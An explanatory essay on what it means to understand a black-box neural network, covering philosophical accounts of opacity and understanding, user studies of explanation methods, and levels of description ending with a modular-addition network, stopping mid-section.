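# What It Means to Understand a Black-Box Model

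## What makes a model a black box

A black-box model is a model whose outputs people can observe without understanding how it produces them. "Model" here means a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Some models are black boxes because a company keeps its program secret. Deep neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots and image recognisers, are more puzzling because their makers can read, copy and change the numbers they consist of, yet often cannot say why a network gave a particular output. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that this tends to shock outsiders, and that they have good reason to worry.

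### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small steps of the same kind. The input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function called the activation function. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the output. "Deep" refers to the number of layers.

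A textbook chapter, *Feedforward Neural Networks*, works through an example with three inputs, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. The output should equal y when x is 1, and z when x is 0. Two units sit between input and output. Their activation function, relu, replaces any negative number with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The output passes through another function, the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A person can choose weights that do the job:

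h₁ = relu(x + y − 1)
h₂ = relu(−x + z)
output = sigmoid(−5 + 10h₁ + 10h₂)

When x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, h₁ is 1, h₂ is relu(−1) = 0, and the output is sigmoid(5), about 0.993. If y changes to 0, h₁ drops to 0 and the output becomes sigmoid(−5), about 0.007. We can easily read from the weights that h₁ is 1 only when x and y are both 1, h₂ is 1 only when x is 0 and z is 1, and the output is high when either h₁ or h₂ is 1.

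Nobody chooses the weights of a real network this way. Engineers start with random weights and let a training algorithm adjust them. The algorithm computes the network's outputs for examples with known right answers, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, and works out for each weight which way the loss slopes. It then takes a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

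This procedure is gradient descent. After 10,000 passes over the data for the same little task, the textbook's network had these weights:

h₁ = relu(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
h₂ = relu(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

Its error is 1% in the worst case. Working out four of the eight possible inputs by hand gives the following.

| x, y, z | Right answer | Chosen weights: h₁, h₂ | Output | Trained weights: h₁, h₂ | Output |
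|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.993 | 5.21, 3.79 | 0.999 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.007 | 2.47, 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.993 | 0, 0 | 0.993 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.007 | 2.74, 0.17 | 0.002 |

Anyone with a pocket calculator can follow every step of both versions. But the rule "if x then y else z" is not visible in the trained weights, and the third row looks odd because the output is high although both middle units are at zero. A patient reader can still work out how the weights produce the rule. The constant 4.95 makes the output high by default. The unit h₁ lowers it, except when x is 0 and z is 1, where h₁ is close to zero. The unit h₂ becomes large only when x and y are both 1, where it outweighs h₁. According to the textbook, even this example is hard to explain, and weights as legible as the chosen ones do not occur in practice. Another training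 run can also end with quite different weights.

That example used eleven numbers. The chapter's next network recognises handwritten digits with 97% accuracy on new images. It has 784 inputs, 512 units in the middle and 10 outputs, with about 407,000 weights and biases in total. Buijsman and Durán (2024) write in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that a typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions.

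Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, points out that neural networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know the connections, the behaviour of each unit, the learning rule and the whole training history. They don't know how all this adds up to a particular classification. This is partly because single units, the obvious pieces to study, are the wrong ones. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares them to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until they combine with others, and adds that nobody knows how the alphabet fits together for AI models.

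### Secrecy, schooling and complexity

People call models opaque for different reasons, which need different remedies. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, report Burrell's 2016 distinction between corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Publication can end secrecy and teaching can fix illiteracy, but neither helps much with complexity, which remains a problem even for an expert who has the code and weights.

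American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder cite the computer scientist Rudin, who counts it as a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to follow. Chirimuuta mentions the worry that "black box" is often just a dismissive word for a model that the speaker lacks the training to follow, and avoids this problem by asking only what a person with the best possible information could comprehend. That is the interesting standard for neural networks too, because it sets aside models that people could understand after disclosure or training.

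### Humphreys's definition

The definition that later writers keep returning to is older than the current wave of AI. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was concerned with simulations, for instance of physical systems, that run through more calculations than anyone could check. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if, at t, there are epistemically relevant elements of the process that X does not know. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Ordinary opacity can go away with time and effort. Essential opacity would go away only if X became a different kind of being. Humphreys held that the computations in most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, being too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. (Whether the same holds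 for neural networks, and for good, takes an argument of its own.)

Whether a model counts as a black box depends partly on what "epistemically relevant" means. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a certain step to see that the theorem holds, while another finds the step trivial enough to omit. Stein and Raidl (2026) observe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that writers often leave the phrase vague. It can cover only the steps of the computation or, more broadly, the whole modelling process, including the choice of parameters.

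The narrow reading does not fit neural networks well. Someone who has computed the third row of the table knows every step and may still have no idea why the output is high. For their own case, Doboszewski and Elder prefer the philosopher Winsberg's looser characterisation, on which climate models are opaque to the extent that modellers do not fully grasp why the models succeed or fail. This seems right for neural networks too. Opacity is then a person's lack of knowledge of the facts that explain how a system gets from input to output, and a list of the steps may not supply those facts. Humphreys later moved in a similar direction. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he described deep networks in 2021 as *representationally* opaque, meaning both that people know little about how a network builds its model of a phenomenon and that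 they cannot tell how the finished model represents it.

On any of these accounts, opacity is a relation between a system and a person, so calling a model a black box is incomplete without saying for whom. Humphreys defines opacity relative to an agent at a particular time. COMPAS is opaque to a defendant but presumably not to the people who wrote it. The trained toy network is opaque to a reader who has seen only its weights, but stops being opaque once that reader has worked out what h₁ and h₂ do, even though the weights have not changed.

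An opaque model can still be reliable. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can safely use an opaque method to reconstruct images of black holes, as long as they can check the results independently with other methods. People can have good reason to trust an output without knowing what produced it, much as they trusted microscopes before they had a full theory of them.

### Which property of a network does the damage

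Different writers have attributed the opacity of neural networks to their size, their use of continuous quantities, their nonlinearity (doubling an input need not double the output), their reliance on internal quantities to which nobody has assigned a meaning, and their training on small batches of data in a particular order. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, tests these explanations one by one after distinguishing two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts cannot tell, by inspecting it, why in general it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot tell how its training data produced its weights. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that earlier patients with these symptoms had cancer.

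Søgaard tests each property suspected of making models opaque by adding it to a model that everyone finds clear and checking whether the model becomes opaque. The clear models are small decision trees, which are nested if-else rules, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine a separate probability for each feature of the input. Most of the properties don't make a model opaque. Small decision trees are already nonlinear, and Naive Bayes already uses continuous probabilities, yet both are clear. Internal quantities don't cause opacity by themselves either, since a tree that branches on mass, which is volume times density, is as clear as one that branches on volume. Size is enough for inference-opacity, because nobody could follow a decision tree with a million nested conditions. It is not enough for training-opacity, because each probability in an enormous Naive Bayes model is still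 a plain statistic that anyone can recompute from the data. Training in ordered batches is enough for training-opacity but not for inference-opacity. A network with only two weights is easy to read, but the value of each weight may depend on the order in which thousands of examples arrived, and usually nobody records that order.

Søgaard concludes that inference-opacity stems from size and training-opacity from incremental training, and hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque. The toy network partly supports this, since a reader can understand its eleven numbers after a few minutes' work. But the version with chosen weights is far easier to read, even though it has the same units and connections and only three fewer non-zero numbers. So the arrangement of the numbers must affect how large a network can grow before a reader can no longer understand it. Søgaard grants that some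 parameters play more complex roles than others but maintains that opacity still results from size, while acknowledging having no proof that size is the only source.

The claim about training looks less secure. Søgaard reports that two networks with different random starting weights, trained on the same data in the same order, respond to different examples, which suggests that the starting point matters as well as the order. Stein and Raidl count this sensitivity to starting weights as one of three sources of what they call learning opacity. In one experiment they cite, a network with starting weights drawn from one bell curve learned its task, while the same network with weights from a slightly different bell curve never settled on a solution. The other two sources are sensitivity to the training data and feedback, in which each weight's step depends on the current values of all the other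 weights and changes the conditions for the next step. Stein and Raidl want to explain the whole course of training, while Søgaard is concerned only with how the data fixed the final weights, so the two accounts do not flatly contradict each other. All three agree that looking at the finished weights does not show how they arose. Stein and Raidl also suggest that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a procedure without these properties would no longer be the kind of learning that networks do.

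In 2022, the philosopher Boge drew a related distinction between opacity about *how* a network changes in response to data and opacity about *what* it has learned. Boge treats these as two dimensions because the second does not reduce to the first. An engineer with a perfect theory of gradient descent might not know which pattern a network picked up in a set of X-rays, while a radiologist who knows nothing about gradient descent might identify it. Boge also holds that opacity about what was learned is unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts this, or at least doubts that, if it is unique to them, it can be the same thing as inference-opacity, which people commonly attribute to other learning methods too.

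### Explaining one output, explaining the model

A *local* explanation of a model describes why it gave a particular output for a particular input, while a *global* explanation describes how it behaves across all its inputs. For the toy network and the input 0, 0, 1, a local explanation is that neither middle unit was active, so the constant 4.95 determined the result. This is true and complete for that input but explains almost nothing about the other seven. "If x then y else z", together with an account of how the two units implement it, is a global explanation. A rejected loan applicant may need only a local explanation, but an engineer who wants to know what a network will do next month on untried inputs needs something closer to a global one, which is also what Søgaard's phrase "in general" requires.

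Neither kind is an explanation of the world. Buijsman and Durán distinguish how a model arrived at its prediction from why the predicted phenomenon occurs. A biologist who knew exactly how a program predicts a protein's shape might still not know how the protein folds in a cell.

There are also two ways to get a model that someone can explain. One is to build it *simple by design*. For example, a small decision tree of Søgaard's labels red cylinders and blue boxes 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders 0. The tree is its own explanation. The other way is to train a large network first and then apply a separate *post hoc* explanation method, which usually produces a simpler approximation. A common example is the saliency map, which scores how much each part of an input influenced the output. Søgaard notes that research has found saliency maps unreliable. Engineers can sometimes remove 19 of every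 20 weights from a network with little loss of accuracy, but a network that started with a million weights would still have 50,000, too many for a person to follow.

Søgaard compares post hoc explanation to writing a summary. A half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out more than a one-page summary, and a smaller approximation of a network is similarly easier to grasp but usually less faithful to the original. Søgaard formulates this trade-off as finding the approximation that minimises its disagreement with the network's outputs plus its number of parameters multiplied by a factor for how much brevity matters. The formula compares only outputs, so an approximation could score well and still reach its answers differently from the network.

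That possibility raises harder questions. What must a person be able to do with an explanation to count as understanding the model? Should the explanation describe single weights, larger parts or the overall task? When is a simplified description true of the network rather than just convenient? How much depends on who is asking? How far have researchers got in understanding the large language models behind today's chatbots? And if some networks remain black boxes even to the best-informed people, is that because exact explanations are too long, human minds are too limited, or the networks use concepts that people do not have?

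## What understanding a model consists in, and how it is tested

Someone can know every weight in a network and still not understand it, so understanding must take more than knowing the facts. Philosophers of science have argued for about twenty years over what else it takes, mostly with scientific theories in mind. Their answers apply easily to models, and computer scientists have tested several of the abilities involved.

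### Four people and a credit score

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by this formula:

score = 60 + 5 × income − 2 × debt − 10 × late payments

Income is in thousands of dollars a month, debt is in thousands of dollars, and only late payments from the past year count. The bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 60. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month, owes $10,000 and has paid late once scores 60 + 20 − 20 − 10 = 50, so the bank refuses the loan.

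Four people know different things about this decision. Ana has a letter in which the bank truthfully gives the late payment and the debt as its reasons, but she knows nothing else about the scoring. Ben has never seen the formula, but he has a spreadsheet of the bank's decision for every possible applicant. It has 27,573 rows, covering monthly incomes up to $20,000 and debts up to $100,000, both in whole thousands, and up to 12 late payments. Chloe has the formula and works out each case on a calculator, with no sense of the answer beforehand. Dev also has the formula, and has noticed that one late payment lowers the score as much as $5,000 more debt or $2,000 less monthly income. Dev sees at once that the applicant was 10 points short and would have been approved with one fewer late payment, $5,000 less debt or $2,000 more monthly income.

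For the philosophers Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa, understanding means grasping a correct explanation. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) cites Khalifa's strong version of this view, on which a good theory of explanation already captures everything about scientific understanding that matters to philosophy. Henk de Regt also requires a particular skill. As Beisbart explains in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, de Regt holds that the explanation must rest on an intelligible theory, and a theory is intelligible to people who can see its consequences without exact calculation. James Woodward's work on causal explanation suggests another criterion, the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed in 2019 that understanding is a kind of compression, which consists in having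 a short description of something and being able to use it.

| | Correct explanation | Sees consequences without calculation | Answers what-if questions | Short, usable description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes, a thin one | No | No | No |
| Ben | No | No, has no theory | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring the ability to answer what-if questions does not by itself rule Ben out, though Woodward might not accept a bare list of answers as an explanation. Engineers who have a copy of a neural network are in much the same position. They can find out what the output would be if one word of the input were different by changing the word and running the network again. If that were enough for understanding, no network would be a black box to anyone with a copy of it. Beisbart considers a related suggestion, that scientists could use a network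 to draw the inferences that understanding requires, but objects that the scientist and the computer would then have this ability together, while the question was what the scientist understands. This objection seems right, so a test of understanding should measure what people can do without running the model.

On Alison Hills's more detailed account of the abilities, as Beisbart summarizes it, a person who understands why something happened can follow someone else's explanation of it, restate that explanation in their own words, and reason from the explanation to the event and back. They can also reason this way about similar cases, such as an applicant with two late payments and a higher income. Beisbart requires abilities of this kind, but also requires that the explanation be correct in central respects and that the person accept it and have good reason to. Someone who had guessed the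 bank's formula could do everything Dev does but would have no grounds for relying on the results.

Understanding also comes in degrees. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the example of a layperson who learns from a climate scientist why wildfires have become more frequent. The layperson understands this to some extent, though less well than the scientist. By the same reasoning, Ana may understand the refusal a little. So the accounts agree about Dev and disagree mainly about how much the other three understand.

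### Páez on the aim of explainable AI

Explainable AI is the field that develops methods for explaining models and their outputs. Páez argues that it should aim at understanding rather than explanation, because nobody can tell whether an explanation has succeeded without an account of what understanding a model means. Another reason is that philosophers have traditionally required explanations to be true, and Páez holds that nobody can give a true causal explanation of a deep network's decisions. Understanding may not require a fully true description, since many philosophers think that people can gain it from simplified and partly false ones. Páez adds that the right description depends on who needs it.

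The claim about truth seems too strong. The toy network with eleven trained numbers has a true and complete explanation, and researchers have to find out case by case how far this extends to larger networks. But the proposal does not depend on the claim, because even a true explanation can leave a person without understanding. Páez describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but could not say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Answering such questions takes some knowledge of how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding one of a model's decisions likewise takes some understanding of the model, or at least of the part that bears on the decision.

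Páez therefore doubts what psychologists call functional understanding. The functional explanation of why an alarm clock beeps is that its owner set it to wake her, and the mechanistic explanation is that a circuit has connected the buzzer to the power supply. Functional reasoning is often easier, and people readily generalise from it. For a model, it covers what the model is for and which inputs go with which outputs, but not how the model works inside. Many popular tools offer only this kind of understanding. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Páez thinks that anyone content with this is trusting the model as they would a reliable oracle. The patterns a model learned from past data may not hold in future data, and its record of accuracy does not show which patterns it uses or help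 a court decide who is to blame for a harmful decision.

One of Fleisher's examples partly counts against Páez. A classifier was good at telling photographs of wolves from those of huskies, and LIME revealed that it was responding to the snow in the background. A purely functional method thus exposed the kind of bad pattern that worries Páez. But it did so for photographs that somebody chose to examine, and Páez's point still holds for inputs that nobody has tried. Someone who knows the mechanism has a reason, beyond a small sample of tested inputs, to expect a generalisation to hold.

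### Can an opaque model explain the world?

A scientist may not care how a network works if it helps explain a disease or the weather. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that the main obstacle to such explanations is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models.

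Sullivan starts from Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is not opaque. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds, the two kinds occupy separate areas. At first this showed only how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences. To use the model to explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that such preferences drive people's moves, and they found some limited evidence years later. It did not matter whether the model ran on a computer or a checkerboard, or in which programming language. Sullivan infers that people can use a model to explain something without knowing many of the details of how the model works.

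Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that detects skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong, and the network can help a doctor to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, which researchers trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It predicts better than its competitors, but the link is weaker. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
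- A network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence orientation, although the network also picked up on grooming and on conventions for profile pictures. Here the link is very weak.

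The networks differ in how much understanding they give although their opacity is the same, so Sullivan attributes the difference to the link.

The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it cannot show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three cases share it. Opacity and link uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. People couldn't ask whether snow is a reliable sign of a wolf until they knew that the classifier was using snow, so they sometimes have to understand a model better before they can reduce link uncertainty. Sullivan concedes part of this, accepting that people would understand little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs, and relies on general knowledge of training and on saliency maps to provide the rest. Saliency maps are weak support, however, given Søgaard's report that they have proved unreliable.

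Critics reply that Sullivan's claim is right only for a weak notion of understanding. Beisbart agrees that opaque networks provide understanding if any useful information scientists get from them counts, such as suggested hypotheses or correlations worth studying. Understanding why a particular thunderstorm occurred requires more. The network would have to contain an explanation, and scientists would have to know that it does, accept the explanation with good reason and be able to reason with it. Beisbart discusses a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading European model, although their makers had put in hardly any meteorology. Conventional weather simulations contain the equations of fluid motion, which also help explain many other things, but nobody knows whether the networks contain anything comparable.

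Work by Lemos and colleagues in 2023 is a possible counterexample. They trained a network on the orbits of the planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in two of Newton's laws of motion.

Beisbart's standard seems better for explanations of actual events, because without it, a reliable oracle would count as explaining everything it predicted. Sullivan's point about evidence still holds, since even a fully transparent model needs evidence linking it to the world. But a good link to the world doesn't help an engineer understand the model itself.

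### What clear models do for people

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tests of abilities like these, and many later experiments have used them in some form. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts how the output will change if the input is changed in a given way. This is close to Woodward's what-if questions. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used models far simpler than those behind current chatbots, so they are now useful mostly for what they showed about people.

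In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model, a weighted sum like the bank's formula. Some had a model with two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, while others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, and others saw only the predictions. For ordinary apartments everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

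In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, while those who could see all eight weights did worse than even people who saw no weights. This fits de Regt's criterion well, since seeing eight weights helps little if a person can't quickly tell what prediction they produce together.

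Being able to simulate the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to accept its predictions, but people given the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than people given the opaque eight-feature one. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

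The same thing happened in a second experiment, which divided all the prices by ten to bring them closer to those in the rest of the country, but not in a third, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination was unusual. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but the difference nearly disappeared when there was one.

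These people may still have understood the model, because noticing the error took knowledge of apartments and some attention to the case, as well as knowledge of the weights. But the experiments are good evidence that predicting a model's output and noticing when it is wrong are separate abilities, so a person who passes a test of prediction may still miss the model's errors.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to use. They invented aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants read if-then rules about which foods an alien liked in various circumstances, or which medicines suited its symptoms. They then used the rules to recommend a food or medicine, check a recommendation the researchers suggested, or judge whether a change in the circumstances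 would alter that recommendation. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same condition recurred.

New concepts affected people's performance more than repeated conditions did, in both settings and in all three tasks. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that additional lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition did. This complicates the view of understanding as compression, because a new concept can shorten an explanation but may take more effort to learn than the shortening saves. A simple count of parameters, such as the one in Søgaard's trade-off between brevity and faithfulness, would not include that effort.

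### Whether explanations help people predict a network

Real networks are harder to read than two weights or a page of rules, so most people have to rely on post hoc explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether these explanations help people predict what a network will do. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a person's records whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and the analysis covered 2,166 of their predictions.

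Such a test is easy to get wrong. LIME's explanations include the predicted output, so anyone who sees one for the test case can read the answer from it. If the model is usually right, people can also do well by judging the review themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore never showed people an explanation of the case they had to predict, and they chose cases so that the model's correct and incorrect answers were equally common. They also measured people's accuracy on the same cases before showing any explanations, which gave a baseline of 63% for the reviews and 71% for the income records.

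The study compared five explanation methods. LIME lists the most influential words or features with their weights. Anchor gives a condition under which the output will probably stay the same. The prototype method shows a similar known example, and the decision boundary method shows a series of small changes that flips the output. The composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations.

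| Method | Reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns of numbers and the last two divide the same responses in different ways. Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level, and twenty comparisons would produce about one such result by chance even if no method worked. But the margins of error range from about 8 to 13 points, so the study may have missed moderate benefits from some of the other methods.

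Like the bank's letter to Ana, an explanation can be correct about one case and still leave a person unable to predict the next. Anchor's explanation had this problem on one test item. The network had rated a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. Hase and Bansal then changed three words, including "bittersweet", and the network's rating became negative. Anchor's explanation didn't help predict this change, because it described only what happens when the word is present. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

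Another weakness of prediction tests is that people can pass them without knowing anything about how the model works. If the test questions resemble questions whose answers are already known, people can predict the model's answers by interpolating between the known ones. To address this, *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses yes-or-no test questions that differ systematically from the examples provided beforehand. But if a model usually answers correctly, an explanation that merely argues for the correct answer will help people predict the model's answer even on unfamiliar questions. This is true even if the method that produced the explanation had no access to the model's internals.

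These experiments illustrate Páez's worry about functional understanding. Correctly predicting a model's output is better evidence of understanding when the case is unfamiliar, when the output is wrong, and when the person can also give the right reason. Participants in most of these experiments were not asked for reasons.

Expertise does not seem to protect people much from misunderstanding the tools used to explain models. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied two common tools by observing 11 data scientists and surveying another 197. One tool builds models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, and the other, SHAP, divides a model's output among its features. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what their charts showed. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies with similar findings among both professionals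 and ordinary users.

### Why the feeling of understanding is poor evidence

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, such as the capitals of countries, and of procedures, such as how to bake cookies.

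Rozenblit and Keil offered several reasons why people especially overestimate their understanding of mechanisms. People can see many of a device's parts and mistake what they could work out by looking at it for something they already know. A device also has parts within parts, so someone who understands how the large parts fit together may feel that they understand the smaller ones too. And people seldom have to explain how a device such as a lock works, so they have little chance to discover that they can't.

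Models seem likely to produce the same illusion. A chart that ranks income, debt and late payments by importance is easy to read, but a reader may not notice that it omits how the three combine. The experiments give some direct evidence. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its answer. For the reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, and the range for the income records was almost the same, so ratings and accuracy may be weakly related or not related at all. People gave the composite explanations some of the highest ratings, although they raised accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 points. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature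 one, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

Beisbart cites the philosopher J. D. Trout's warning that many explanations in the history of science came with a satisfying sense of understanding, though they explain very little by current standards. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, make a similar charge against post hoc explanations in general, which they say produce "ersatz understanding". Fleisher thinks this goes too far, because an approximate explanation can still give real understanding. Neither side disputes that a person can feel they understand something whether or not they do.

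The people in Rozenblit and Keil's study became more realistic about how much they understood after trying to write an explanation down. Someone who believes they understand a model can also test their explanation, since a model is easier to test than most things. They can write down what they expect the model to output for some unfamiliar inputs, and why, and then run it to check.

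## Levels at which the same model can be described

The *level* of a description is its degree of detail and its vocabulary, which can range from single numbers to the overall task. For the toy network with eleven trained numbers and the input 0, 0, 1, one person might explain the expected output by writing "both middle units are at zero, so only the constant 4.95 counts", and another might write "x is 0, so the output should equal z". Both are right, but they answer different questions. Two people can disagree about whether they understand a network merely because they have different levels in mind.

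### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

The best-known scheme of levels comes from Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision and explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level describes what the machine does and why. The register adds prices because addition matches what people expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions mathematically define addition, so a register that multiplied prices would be doing the wrong job even if it ran smoothly.

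The next level down describes how the machine adds. It specifies a representation of the numbers and an algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure that works on that representation. A register might use ordinary decimal digits and add from the right, carrying whenever a column exceeds 9. The representation matters because it makes some facts easy to see and others hard. For example, powers of 10 are easy to recognize in decimal but powers of 2 are not, and the reverse is true in binary.

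The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors, and two engineers once built a machine out of wooden construction toys that played unbeatable tic-tac-toe. Marr calls the levels only loosely coupled because each leaves so much open at the others, and some facts can be explained at just one or two of them. The afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by physical mechanism. Neurons also play a part when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, but few people would accept an explanation that left out that the drawing fits two three-dimensional shapes.

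Marr thought researchers neglected the top level most. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because no one can understand the shape of a feather without knowing some aerodynamics.

A decade earlier, the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar distinction between ways of predicting a system. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves from one of three "stances".

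| Stance | What the prediction relies on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The machine's physical state and the laws of nature | Far too much to calculate |
| Design | The program, or the function of each part | A part breaks down |
| Intentional | The machine's goals and information, and the assumption that it will make the best move | The program plays badly, or the predictor cannot find the best move |

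A person taking the intentional stance treats the computer as if it had beliefs and desires. Whether it really has them makes no difference to the prediction. According to Dennett, the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to work out what a rational player would do. The same person can take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

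The two schemes match only roughly, since Marr was asking what a complete explanation contains and Dennett what a person needs to make a prediction. But under both, a person can know a great deal about a system without knowing its mechanism. Trained networks fit the design stance awkwardly because nobody drew up a design, though the stance can still apply. Dennett counts a gardener's prediction that heavy pruning will produce denser leaves as a design-stance prediction, although nobody designed the tree. Without a design to consult, researchers have to discover a network's functional parts before they can use them to make predictions.

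### One network from its weights to its task

The clearest case in which researchers have done this is probably a small network that adds numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is one full turn plus 37 hours, so the answer is 37.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task. Transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, contain *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the input to another. This one had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 ordinary units. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. After about 10,000 passes over the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

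At the lowest level, the network itself is a list of numbers, about 227,000 weights and biases going by its dimensions. The chip that does the multiplications is a lower level, but the same weights would give practically the same outputs on another chip or on paper. A person could use these numbers to compute the score that the network gives to each of the 113 possible answers for any pair, though nothing about the list suggests addition.

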